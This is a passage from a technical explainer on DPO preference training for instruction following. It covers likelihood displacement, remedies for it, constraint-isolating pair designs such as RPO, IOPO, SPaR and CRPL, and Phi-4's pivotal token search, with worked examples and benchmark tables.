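and the loss falls from 0.693 to $\log(1+e^{-2.8})$, or about 0.059. By DPO's measure this is a great success, although the chosen answer is now $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely.

For a 100-token answer, that number corresponds to a modest fall in the typical probability of each token, from about 0.61 to 0.55. Any particular long answer was already extremely unlikely, so whether the model would write that exact text hardly matters. The effect on adherence depends on which answers become more likely instead.

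*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report this effect. In one training run in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. The chosen answer's trend resembles that of the VFF scores under DPO alone, although those scores are pass rates rather than log-probabilities.

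Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement and show when it happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. For a very small training step on one pair, the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The first term is the push towards the chosen answer, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down. If the two gradients are at right angles, the second term is zero and the chosen answer becomes more likely. If they point in nearly the same direction and the rejected answer's gradient is longer, the second term is larger than the first and the chosen answer becomes less likely.

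Similar answers are therefore the risky ones. Razin and colleagues developed a similarity measure called the CHES score, which has the same form as the expression above with its sign reversed, but replaces each gradient with the sum of the model's internal vectors for an answer. When they ran DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen answers' log-probabilities fell further in groups with higher CHES scores and rose in groups with low scores. Similarity of wording, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the effect.

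In pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. The same is usually true of pairs that teach a maximum length, because the rejected answer exceeds the limit. Such pairs may be especially prone to displacement, although Razin and colleagues did not test them.

### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To see both cases clearly, they trained models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B, a small Ai2 model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and variants of "Yes" became more likely.

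The effect was also harmful in a more realistic experiment. Llama 3 8B Instruct generated two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts and was then trained with DPO to favour refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. After training, the model refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%. The rate fell by a similar amount on test prompts.

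Displacement can reduce exact adherence even when it doesn't harm chat quality. When the team trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the probability of lowercase "yes" rose. They class this as benign because the meaning is the same. But if the prompt had required a capital letter, a verifier would have marked the lowercase answer as wrong.

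In a related result, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single training step on one pair made the chosen answer and others of similar meaning more likely, but hardly affected unrelated ones. For the Lisbon prompt, a similar answer might describe the same hills and trams with commas. The study does not test whether answers in the same format as the chosen one also become more likely.

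### Poems, slogans and maths

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, explain the effect differently. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and find that the derivative for the rejected answer is $\pi_w/\pi_l$ times as large in magnitude as the one for the chosen answer. In the numerical example above, this ratio grows from $e^2$, or about 7, to $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. They argue that DPO therefore mostly suppresses rejected answers, and that the probability of chosen answers can fall too because the two share many tokens.

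The ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because training changes the model's parameters, and the two log-probabilities have equal weight in the parameter gradient. That weight shrinks as the margin grows. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are similar in size.

They also compared DPO with PPO on tasks with strict formats, using Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese and English model. For classical Chinese poems, rules in code checked features such as the number of lines and the rhyme. For slogans, they checked the word count and the content.

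| Test (scores from 0 to 1) | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem: number of lines | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Poem: words per line | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Poem: rhyme | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Poem: tone pattern | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Poem: title | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Slogan: word count | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Slogan: content | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

PPO did better than DPO on every measure except the number of lines, although with 1,000 test prompts per task the smallest differences could be noise. Yan and colleagues attribute PPO's lead to the flaws they identify in DPO. But DPO still improved every score by at least 0.11, so this is evidence that it improves adherence, but by less than PPO. They don't report the answers' log-probabilities for these runs, so it isn't known whether displacement occurred.

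They do report log-probabilities for their maths runs, and these count against a simple link between displacement and poor results. They trained two Baichuan2 models on four kinds of pairs, with the chosen and rejected answers each coming either from Baichuan2-33B or from elsewhere. The chosen answers became less likely only when both answers came from Baichuan2-33B, and those pairs gave both models their best overall score for fully correct solutions. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 0.05 per token, or 10 over a 200-token answer, as large a fall as in the numerical example, but its maths score rose from 32.2% to 37.1%. With two of the other kinds of pairs, its chosen answers became more likely and its maths score fell.

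### Adding an SFT term and other remedies

A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The extra term increases the loss whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. In the numerical example, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 10, which adds $10\gamma$ to the loss, while the DPO part fell by 0.634. If $\gamma$ is above about 0.063, this change increases the total loss instead of reducing it.

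In Razin and colleagues' experiment with unsafe prompts, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering the data to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. High-scoring pairs mostly contained two refusals or two harmful answers, so the filter favoured pairs with only one refusal.

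Yan and colleagues analyse the SFT term mathematically but report no language-model results for it. They did test Flex-DPO, which gives the two answers separate weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Flex}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta^+\rho(y_w) - \beta^-\rho(y_l)\big)$$

Lowering $\beta^-$ reduces the benefit of suppressing the rejected answer. With $\beta^+$ kept at 0.1, the change in the numerical example still lowers the loss to 0.12 when $\beta^-$ is 0.08, but raises it to 0.82 when $\beta^-$ is 0.02.

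Yan and colleagues found that poem scores improved as they lowered $\beta^-$ from 0.1 to about 0.08, then declined with further reductions. They suspect that a very small $\beta^-$ makes DPO behave like SFT on the chosen answers. On maths, Flex-DPO beat ordinary DPO by 0.1 to 1.0 points, which is within noise.

SLiC, an older preference method, combines an SFT term with a different way of enforcing the margin. It did worse than ordinary DPO on poems, so adding an SFT term doesn't guarantee better adherence to format, though the rest of SLiC's loss may explain the result. BDPO also limits the benefit of suppressing the rejected answer, but its improvement over ordinary DPO on IFEval was close to the noise too.

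### Whether displacement explains the VFF losses

None of these studies shows that displacement caused the decline under DPO alone in the VFF experiment. Wang and colleagues don't report the log-probabilities of the chosen answers, so it isn't known whether those probabilities fell.

The benefit of running SFT first is also hard to explain this way. SFT makes the chosen answers more likely before DPO begins, but unlike an SFT term in the loss, it doesn't stop DPO from making them less likely again. Razin and colleagues ran SFT on the preferred words before DPO in their one-word experiments, and displacement still occurred. VFF pairs also always contain one passing and one failing answer. In the experiment with unsafe prompts, pairs with one answer of each kind were less harmful.

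Overfitting is another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues trained for eight epochs in total, and stage 1 had only about a thousand pairs. When Yan and colleagues ran DPO on maths pairs, in the second epoch the model could already distinguish every chosen training answer from the rejected one. Further training on such pairs adds little and may reinforce accidental differences between the answers. In Tülu 3's early trials, three passes over the preference data also gave a lower average than one.

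The way the team sampled answers may explain why SFT helped. The model wrote its passing answers with a failed attempt in its context, so they may differ from what it would write when given the prompt alone. SFT would make the model more likely to produce such answers before DPO. But SFT alone barely changed the stage 1 scores, and it isn't clear why such a small change would make DPO so much more effective.

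Repeating the DPO-only run with an SFT term, and recording the chosen answers' log-probabilities at each stage, would separate these explanations. If the log-probabilities fell in the original run, and the SFT term prevented both that fall and the decline in VFF scores, displacement would be the likely cause. Running the verifiers on newly sampled answers would show whether the probability had moved to other compliant answers or to ones that break the constraints.

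## Preference pairs designed to isolate a constraint

A passing and a failing answer to the same prompt usually differ in many other ways, such as content, length and tone, and DPO responds to all of these differences. When a prompt has several constraints, the better of two answers may still break one of them. Several teams have tried to build pairs in which compliance is the main difference.

Suppose the Lisbon prompt has a third constraint, so that it reads "Describe Lisbon in exactly three bullet points, without commas, in at most 50 words." A model writes two answers.

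| Answer | Exactly three bullets | No commas | At most 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, 70 words | yes | yes | no |
| Q, 45 words | no | no | yes |

A developer who counts how many constraints each response meets will choose P. Training on this pair then favours following the bullet and comma constraints, but it also favours breaking the length limit, because P is too long and Q isn't.

One obvious solution is to choose only answers that meet every constraint, but these can be hard to find. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, sampled five answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They could form a pair with a fully compliant chosen answer 59% of the time with fewer than five constraints, but only 23% with five or more. Asking GPT-4o-mini to revise the best answer raised these figures to 81% and 28%.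 DPO-Pareto would discard the pair of P and Q, because each passes a check that the other fails.

### Rewriting the prompt to fit the answer

Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) keeps both answers and changes the prompt. A language model reverses each constraint that the chosen answer broke. For P, the prompt becomes "Describe Lisbon in exactly three bullet points, without commas, in more than 50 words." P now meets all three constraints and Q meets none.

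The same two answers also form a second pair, with Q as the chosen answer. Its prompt requires at least one comma, at most 50 words, and any number of bullet points except three. As with length-instructed pairs, each answer is chosen once and rejected once.

The loss has one addition to ordinary DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)] - \gamma g\big)$$

Both log-ratios use the rewritten prompt, and $g$ is the number of constraints on which the answers differ. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.05. For P and Q, $g$ is 3, so the margin must reach 1.5 before the loss falls to 0.69, its starting value in ordinary DPO. Pairs that differ on more constraints therefore need a larger margin.

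Reversing a constraint is usually easy. In a manual check of 500 reversals, 85.2% were perfect, 4.0% had a slight error, and 8.4% were unacceptable. In one flawed reversal, the model turned "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" into "Replies must end with a period", but a reply ending in a question mark would break both. The other 2.4% of constraints had no clear opposite, such as "The target audience is high school girls."

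The training data were conversations in which a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) set the constraints. The team tested the models on SysBench, which has the same structure, and on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval's prompts to three turns and translates them into other languages. The score on Multi-IF's first turn is the closest equivalent to an IFEval score. Each figure below is the average of IFEval's four accuracy measures over the English and Chinese prompts.

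| Model | Turn | Before | SFT | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 76.4 | 73.4 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 | 51.2 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 67.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 86.9 |
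| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 64.4 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |

Ordinary DPO changed the first-turn score by less than a point in every model. RPO raised it by 2.8 points in both Llama models and by 0.8 in both Qwen models, so the gain varied with model family, not size. By the third turn, RPO led DPO by 2.1 to 5.0 points. On SysBench, it led by 1.1 to 7.2 points.

The first-turn gains are small compared with the sampling error. Multi-IF has 4,501 conversations in eight languages, so two languages of typical size would have about 1,100. With that many conversations, a score near 77% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The Llama gains are just over two standard errors, and the Qwen gains are under one.

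RPO outperformed DPO even when both used the same number of preference pairs. With 5,000 pairs each, Llama 3.1 8B met every constraint on 70.9% of SysBench instructions after RPO and 66.7% after DPO. RPO produced about 20,000 pairs from the same samples that gave DPO 5,000, but training DPO on 20,000 pairs raised its score only to 66.8%.

Most of RPO's benefit seems to come from rewriting the prompts. With $\gamma$ set to zero, which removes the change to the loss, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.1 over the three turns of Multi-IF, compared with 66.7 for ordinary DPO and 69.2 for full RPO.

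### Contrasting two prompts

*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also changes the prompt, but obtains a good answer to each version. Let $x_1$ be the three-constraint Lisbon prompt and $y_1$ a compliant answer of 45 words. An LLM changes the last constraint to "in at least 80 words" to make $x_2$, then writes a compliant 90-word answer, $y_2$. Each answer satisfies its own prompt but breaks the last constraint of the other.

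The published loss has two long terms, but it simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y_1\mid x_1)-\rho(y_2\mid x_1)+\rho(y_2\mid x_2)-\rho(y_1\mid x_2)\big]\Big)$$

where $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the log-ratio of an answer given a particular prompt. The first two terms are the ordinary DPO margin for $x_1$, and the last two are the margin for $x_2$. IOPO therefore adds two DPO margins before applying the logistic function, whereas DPO would apply it to each separately.

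This isn't obviously an improvement. Suppose the two pairs have margins of 40 and −10, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Ordinary DPO would give the second pair, which the model has got worse at, a weight of 0.73. IOPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.05, because the large positive margin outweighs the negative one.

The experiments, scored by prompt-level strict accuracy on IFEval, suggest that the new contrasted pairs matter more than the new loss. For the ordinary DPO baseline, Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen2-72B to write an answer that followed the constraints less well than the original. One ablation kept the ordinary DPO loss but used the contrasted pairs.

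| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 51.6 | 74.3 |
| SFT | 52.3 | 71.0 |
| DPO, deliberately worse rejected answers | 52.7 | 71.5 |
| DPO, contrasted pairs | 56.7 | 77.9 |
| IOPO | 59.9 | 78.2 |

With Llama, changing the pairs added 6.4 points, or 35 prompts, and changing the loss added 0.3. With Qwen, changing the pairs added 4.0 points and changing the loss added 3.2. Both gains from changing the loss are less than two standard errors.

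A likely reason is that a model can identify many deliberately bad answers with little information from the constraints. Both answers in a contrasted pair are good, and which one is right depends on the prompt.

Ordinary DPO did much better on TRACE, the team's own test, which has the same kinds of constraint as the training data and uses GPT-4o as the judge. Llama met every constraint on 69.2% of TRACE's multi-constraint prompts, up from 52.9%, while its IFEval score fell by 2.8 points. That drop could be noise, but the gain on TRACE clearly didn't carry over to IFEval.

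### Repairing a failed answer

Another way to limit the differences is to edit a failed answer. If a model's description of Lisbon has three bullets and 45 words but also one comma, an editor can remove the comma and leave the rest alone. The edited text becomes the chosen answer, with the original as the rejected one.

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model called the refiner to judge the answers of a second model, the actor, and try to correct those that fail. If no revision passes, the refiner revises the revisions, building a tree of attempts until one passes or the search budget runs out. *SPaR* then pairs each failed answer with its passing revision and trains the actor on these pairs, using DPO with a small SFT term. The refiner is trained on its own successful corrections and on judgements that match its majority vote. This process ran for three rounds, with about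 5,000 pairs in each.

Cheng and colleagues designed two artificial tasks to test the effect of irrelevant differences between chosen and rejected answers. In one, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. The rejected answer was always in lower case with the wrong count. When the chosen answer was in upper case, the model quickly learned to write capitals but became less accurate at counting than a model trained on lower-case chosen answers.

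In the other task, a story had to begin and end with given sentences. Pairs with the same story in both answers improved the model, while pairs with different stories made it worse than before training. Unlike capital letters, the choice of story should not have been systematically related to the label. Unrelated differences can therefore hurt training even when they should cancel out over many pairs, at least on a narrow task like this.

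The full method raised prompt-level strict accuracy on IFEval in all four models.

| Model | Before | After SFT | After three rounds of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 49.9 | 59.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 70.6 | 73.4 | 78.0 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 68.0 | 68.8 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.1 | not used | 81.3 |

The DPO rounds increased the number of prompts followed correctly by 56 for Mistral and by 23 to 26 for each of the other three models. All four gains are more than twice the standard error of a single score. In Yao and colleagues' runs, DPO on general chat preferences produced a gain of only 12 prompts for a Mistral model of the same size.

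Strict scores overstate the overall improvement, since the loose score rose only from 77.6 for the original Llama 3 8B model to 79.9 after SFT and DPO. SFT raised the strict score but lowered the loose score by 2.2 points, so much of its strict gain probably came from removing extra opening or closing lines. The DPO rounds then raised both scores by about 4.5 points.

It is less certain that this contribution came from the contrast within the pairs. The SELF baseline improves a model using only the corrected answers, without rejected ones. It reached 76.0 with Llama and 68.0 with Mistral, only 11 and 9 prompts below SPaR. Replacing the refined pairs with ordinary ones lowered SPaR's Llama score by 2.6 points, or 14 prompts. Both comparisons favour refined pairs, but the differences are around one standard error.

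The refined pairs also differed less from separately sampled pairs than the method suggests. Their average text similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.85 for separately sampled answers. GPT-4o accepted 79% of 200 corrections by the final refiner, whereas the refiner accepted 90.5% of its own corrections. Some of the chosen answers used in training therefore probably still broke a constraint.

### Checking answers with code or questions

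Even a well-designed pair needs correct labels. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) introduced AutoIF, in which an LLM writes both new instructions and the code to check them. For the Lisbon prompt, the code would count bullets, commas and words. Answers that pass become chosen answers and those that fail become rejected ones. The method makes verified pairs easy to produce, but doesn't by itself limit the other differences between the answers.

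The AutoIF team found no overlapping word sequences between its training data and IFEval. As with the Tülu 3 data, this check can rule out copied prompts, but it can't rule out that the training data includes the same types of constraint as IFEval.

Code can't easily check an instruction such as "in Shakespeare's tone", so An, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *ULTRAIF*, use yes-or-no questions such as "Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone?" They break real user prompts into simpler requests, constraints and matching questions, then train a model to add constraints to other prompts and write the questions for them. An LLM answers these questions about several sampled responses, and its answers determine the preference pairs.

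The method was applied to the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B, with SFT followed by several rounds of DPO. An Instruct model of the same size or larger wrote the SFT answers and judged responses.

| Supervisor and SFT examples | IFEval strict, SFT to DPO | IFEval loose, SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 10,000 | 54.0 to 58.2 | 58.6 to 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 | 55.8 to 56.9 | 58.8 to 64.1 |
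| Llama 3.1 8B, 175,000 | 69.9 to 71.4 | 72.5 to 75.4 |

The strict gains are 23, 6 and 8 prompts, and only the largest is close to two standard errors. The loose gains are larger, at 36, 29 and 16 prompts, so more answers passed only under loose scoring after DPO. The last round also used a different loss, intended to keep chosen answers from becoming less likely, so these figures don't measure DPO alone.

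*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking answers to 108 IFEval prompts. IFEval's own verifiers passed 81 answers and failed 27.

| Method of checking | Non-compliant answers passed | Compliant answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 4 of 27 | 29 of 81 |
| One generated program per prompt | 0 of 27 | 34 of 81 |
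| One generated program per constraint | 0 of 27 | 15 of 81 |

Both kinds of error can harm DPO, because a bad answer that passes can become the chosen one and a good answer that fails can become the rejected one. Models trained with these three kinds of label scored 80.8, 84.0 and 85.4 on the same prompts, in the order of the table. The lowest and highest scores are only five prompts apart, so the labels differ more clearly than the trained models do.

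### Prompts with overlapping answers

Li and colleagues also address a weakness in methods that contrast prompts. IOPO sometimes changes a prompt by adding a constraint. If the new Lisbon prompt also requires a mention of the Tagus, any answer that complies with it complies with the original too, but IOPO's loss would treat that answer as wrong for the original. Deleting a constraint causes the same problem in reverse. IOPO's final LLM check may remove such cases, but the loss cannot represent an answer that is right for both prompts.

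Cross-relational preference learning (CRPL) deliberately includes these cases. It changes one constraint to create a particular relationship between the compliant answers to the two prompts. The possibilities for an original limit of at most 50 words are as follows.

| Relationship | New limit | Lengths that satisfy both prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, stricter | At most 30 words | Up to 30 |
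| Containment, looser | At most 80 words | Up to 50 |
| Partial overlap | 40 to 70 words | 40 to 50 |
| Disjoint | More than 50 words | None |

RPO's reversals are always meant to produce the last of these. In the partial-overlap case, a 30-word answer satisfies only the original prompt, a 60-word answer satisfies only the new prompt, and a 45-word answer satisfies both. CRPL can use the 45-word answer as the chosen answer under either prompt, but the rejected answer must break that prompt's limit. The model sees several different limits, which should make it harder to succeed by just writing shorter or longer answers.

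The team trained models on 433 of IFEval's 541 prompts and tested them on the other 108. DeepSeek v3.1, a much larger model, wrote the answers in the main runs, while the model being trained wrote its own in the "online" runs. The team also reran AutoIF with DPO. All figures are prompt-level strict accuracy.

| Model | Training | IFEval, 108 prompts | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 71.2 | 26.5 |
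| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO on AutoIF pairs | 74.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO on CRPL pairs | 90.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Online DPO with CRPL | 76.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 80.6 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO on AutoIF pairs | 84.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO on CRPL pairs | 88.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Online DPO with CRPL | 85.8 | 27.6 |

The 19.5-point rise for Qwen is the largest IFEval gain from DPO alone in these experiments, and it is much larger than noise would explain, even with only 108 test prompts. But the training and test prompts came from the same benchmark, with the same 25 types of constraint. The gain was also only 5.7 points when the training answers came from Qwen itself instead of DeepSeek. The paper has no run with SFT on DeepSeek's answers, so much of the larger gain could come from imitating a stronger model.

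IFBench is a better test of whether the models learned to follow constraints in general. CRPL raised Qwen's score by 5.5 points and Llama's by 13.9. The standard error is about 2.7 points, so the Llama gain is very clear. But AutoIF did almost as well, with gains of 4.8 and 13.2 points. CRPL's more elaborate pairs had a clear advantage only on the familiar constraints.

The reruns of SPaR and UltraIF were less successful. SPaR changed the IFEval score by about a point or less in both models. UltraIF lowered Qwen's score by 4.1 points and raised Llama's by 3.2, both within the noise on 108 prompts. These results suggest that the gains depend on the model and settings, but they don't refute the original findings, because a rival team ran the comparisons with different starting models from those in the SPaR paper. CRPL did not improve Qwen3-8B's IFEval score, which was already 89.4, but it raised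 the model's IFBench score by 4.0 points.

### Similar constraints, stronger models and SFT

These methods differ in more than the design of their pairs, so their gains are not directly comparable.

| Method | Training constraints compared with IFEval's | What a stronger model supplied | SFT baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Separate list, but with similar rules on length, keywords, commas and JSON | Conversations and labels, but not the paired answers | Yes, on answers from the same conversations |
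| IOPO | Separate list of 26 broader kinds, including length and format | Prompts, answers and labels | Yes, on the same dataset |
| SPaR | Separate list, with less emphasis on length | Starting data for the smaller models | Yes, on other prompts from the same dataset |
| AutoIF, as rerun by Li and colleagues | Code-checkable, like IFEval's | Not specified for the rerun | No |
| UltraIF | Taken from real user prompts | Answers and labels, in the runs with the 70B supervisor | Yes, the starting point for DPO |
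| CRPL | The same 25 types in the main runs | Prompts, verifiers and, in the main runs, answers | No |

The SFT baselines make the RPO and IOPO results more convincing because they rule out imitation of a stronger model's answers as the explanation for the gains. SFT lowered the first-turn Multi-IF score in all four models that Huang and colleagues tested. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it raised Qwen's IFEval score by less than a point and lowered Llama's.

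### How different the two answers should be

SPaR keeps the content of the two answers as similar as possible, and RPO increases the difference in their compliance, so the two ideas are compatible. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 pairs that differed on at least three constraints, it scored 76.5 on the first turn of Multi-IF, compared with 75.1 when the pairs differed on only one. They suggest that large differences are safer because a single error by the judge is less likely to reverse the label.

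Kim and colleagues examined both kinds of difference in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (NAACL 2025). They generated 48,000 prompts from combinations of 23 constraints that programs can check. They made some pairs by sampling complete answers separately and others by using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds answers piece by piece and tries several continuations at each point. Two answers from the same tree can share an opening and then diverge, so any difference in compliance must come from the later part.

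Pairs with shared openings gave small but consistent improvements over separately sampled pairs and made training more stable in difficult settings. This supports the idea behind SPaR, but the improvements were small, which fits the modest effect of removing refinement from SPaR.

Kim and colleagues also varied the contrast in quality between the answers. A high-contrast pair might include one answer that meets all three Lisbon constraints and one that meets none, while in a low-contrast pair the rejected answer might break only the word limit. High-contrast pairs generally worked better, as in the RPO experiment, but a mixture of both often gave the best results. This makes sense because high-contrast pairs give a clear signal, while low-contrast pairs show the model what a near miss looks like.

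Models trained on moderately difficult prompts did better across the tests than models trained on very difficult ones, even when the test prompts were more complex. Adding more constraints to every training prompt is therefore not a reliable way to improve adherence.

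## Phi-4, where reasoning scores rose and IFEval fell

Microsoft made preference pairs for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, to improve its reasoning and its answers overall, and did not design any pairs around constraints. Phi-4's scores are no longer competitive, but *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives results from before and after each round of DPO. Most scores rose, but IFEval fell by 3.2 points.

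The team began with SFT on about 8 billion tokens of maths, coding, reasoning, conversation and safety data. It then ran DPO twice, first on pairs of single tokens that affected whether the model reached the right answer, then on pairs of full answers that GPT-4o had rated. To separate the effects of the two rounds, it also trained a model on the GPT-4o pairs directly after SFT.

| Benchmark | After SFT | Single-token pairs only | GPT-4o pairs only | Both rounds (released model) |
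|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| ArenaHard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. ArenaHard uses GPT-4 to score chat answers, and DROP tests reading comprehension.

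The single-token pairs improved maths and science scores more than the GPT-4o pairs did, but the GPT-4o pairs helped more on ArenaHard. The IFEval scores, 66.2% before DPO and 63.0% after, are almost certainly prompt-level. They match 358 and 341 of the 541 prompts, whereas no whole number of the 834 individual constraints gives 63.0%. The model therefore passed 17 fewer prompts after DPO.

DROP fell too, by about 11 points whenever the team added the GPT-4o pairs. Abdin and colleagues believe the automatic DROP score misrepresents how well the model does on the problems. If the model understood the passages as well as before but worded its answers differently, the GPT-4o pairs may have made it follow a required answer format less reliably, which is close to a loss of adherence.

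### How pivotal token search works

Abdin and colleagues made the single-token pairs with a method called pivotal token search, which is based on the observation that a long solution's success often depends on a few tokens. In one of their examples, GPT-4o had a 31% chance of solving a maths problem when it started writing. One word made success likely, and a later token put it at risk again. If a developer used the whole solution as a chosen answer, DPO would reinforce the risky token along with the helpful one.

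An invented problem illustrates the search. A coat costs 80 euros. A shop cuts the price by 25%, then raises the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? The correct answer is 75 euros.

The model first answers each question many times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one to measure the model's success rate on that question. The team kept only questions with a success rate between 20% and 80%, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard problems.

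The search then estimates the chance of success from various points in one complete solution. To make each estimate, the model writes many new endings from that point, and the program counts how many reach 75 euros.

| Text added to the solution | Chance of a correct final answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| "After the cut, the coat costs 60 euros." | 52% |
| "The rise is 25% of" | 50% |
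| "60" | 96% |
| "euros, which is 15, so the coat costs 75 euros." | 100% |

Sampling new endings after every token would take a lot of compute, so the search compares the chances at the two ends of a stretch of text. If they differ by less than a threshold, say 20 points, it skips the stretch. Otherwise it divides the stretch and checks the parts. Here it skips the opening sentence and the words "The rise is 25% of", and finds the token "60", where the chance jumps by 46 points. The method can miss tokens whose effects cancel within a stretch, such as a rise of 30 points followed by an equal fall.

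Finally, the search builds a preference pair at that token. The prompt is the question plus the solution as far as "The rise is 25% of". The chosen answer is "60", and the rejected answer is another token that the model sometimes writes there, "80", which cuts the chance of success to 4%. If the model picks each token half the time, its overall chance is $0.5 \times 96\% + 0.5 \times 4\% = 50\%$, as in the table. If DPO raises the probability of "60" to 0.8 and lowers that of "80" to 0.2, the chance from this point becomes

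$$0.8 \times 96\% + 0.2 \times 4\% = 77.6\%$$

The rejected token can be a valid choice. In one of the team's algebra examples, the model could cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, but this model was more likely to finish correctly if it cross-multiplied, so the search labelled the token that led to cross-multiplication as preferred.

The team made about 250,000 pairs for this round. Of these, 53% came from multiple-choice questions, 31% from maths and 15% from programming. The remaining 1% dealt with safety and questions the model couldn't answer.

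For these reasoning pairs, success meant a correct final answer or working code. If the coat problem had also banned commas, the search would have skipped a token that led to a comma, because that token would not have changed the chance of reaching 75 euros. The method could target constraints if a verifier judged success by whether the response met them. On the Lisbon prompt, it might then find the word after which the model usually starts a list with commas. Microsoft used the method only for tasks with known answers, such as maths, question answering and coding.

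### What GPT-4o rated

The other round used about 840,000 pairs of full answers. The prompts came from public instruction datasets, and some were about safety. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 generated the answers, so many pairs were off-policy.

GPT-4o judged the answers. It listed the problems with each one, discussed the differences, and then rated accuracy, style and detail from 1 to 5. In about 63% of the pairs the chosen answer was the one with the higher accuracy rating, and in about 32% it was the one with the higher average of all three ratings. The remaining pairs covered safety and unanswerable questions.

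Unlike the judge in Tülu 3, the Phi-4 judge did not rate instruction following separately. It could still list a broken constraint as a problem, and its instructions allowed it to penalise the level of detail if the question specified one. But a broken constraint affected the label only if it lowered one of the three ratings.

As in Tülu 3, averaging the ratings can favour the richer Lisbon description despite its commas. But most of these labels depended on accuracy alone, and the plain description can score higher on accuracy if GPT-4o deducts a point from the richer one for its commas.

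| Answer | Accuracy | Style | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no commas | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.67 |
| Richer, with commas | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 |

If GPT-4o instead scores accuracy only on facts and doesn't deduct the point, the two answers tie on accuracy and the richer one has an even larger lead in average score.

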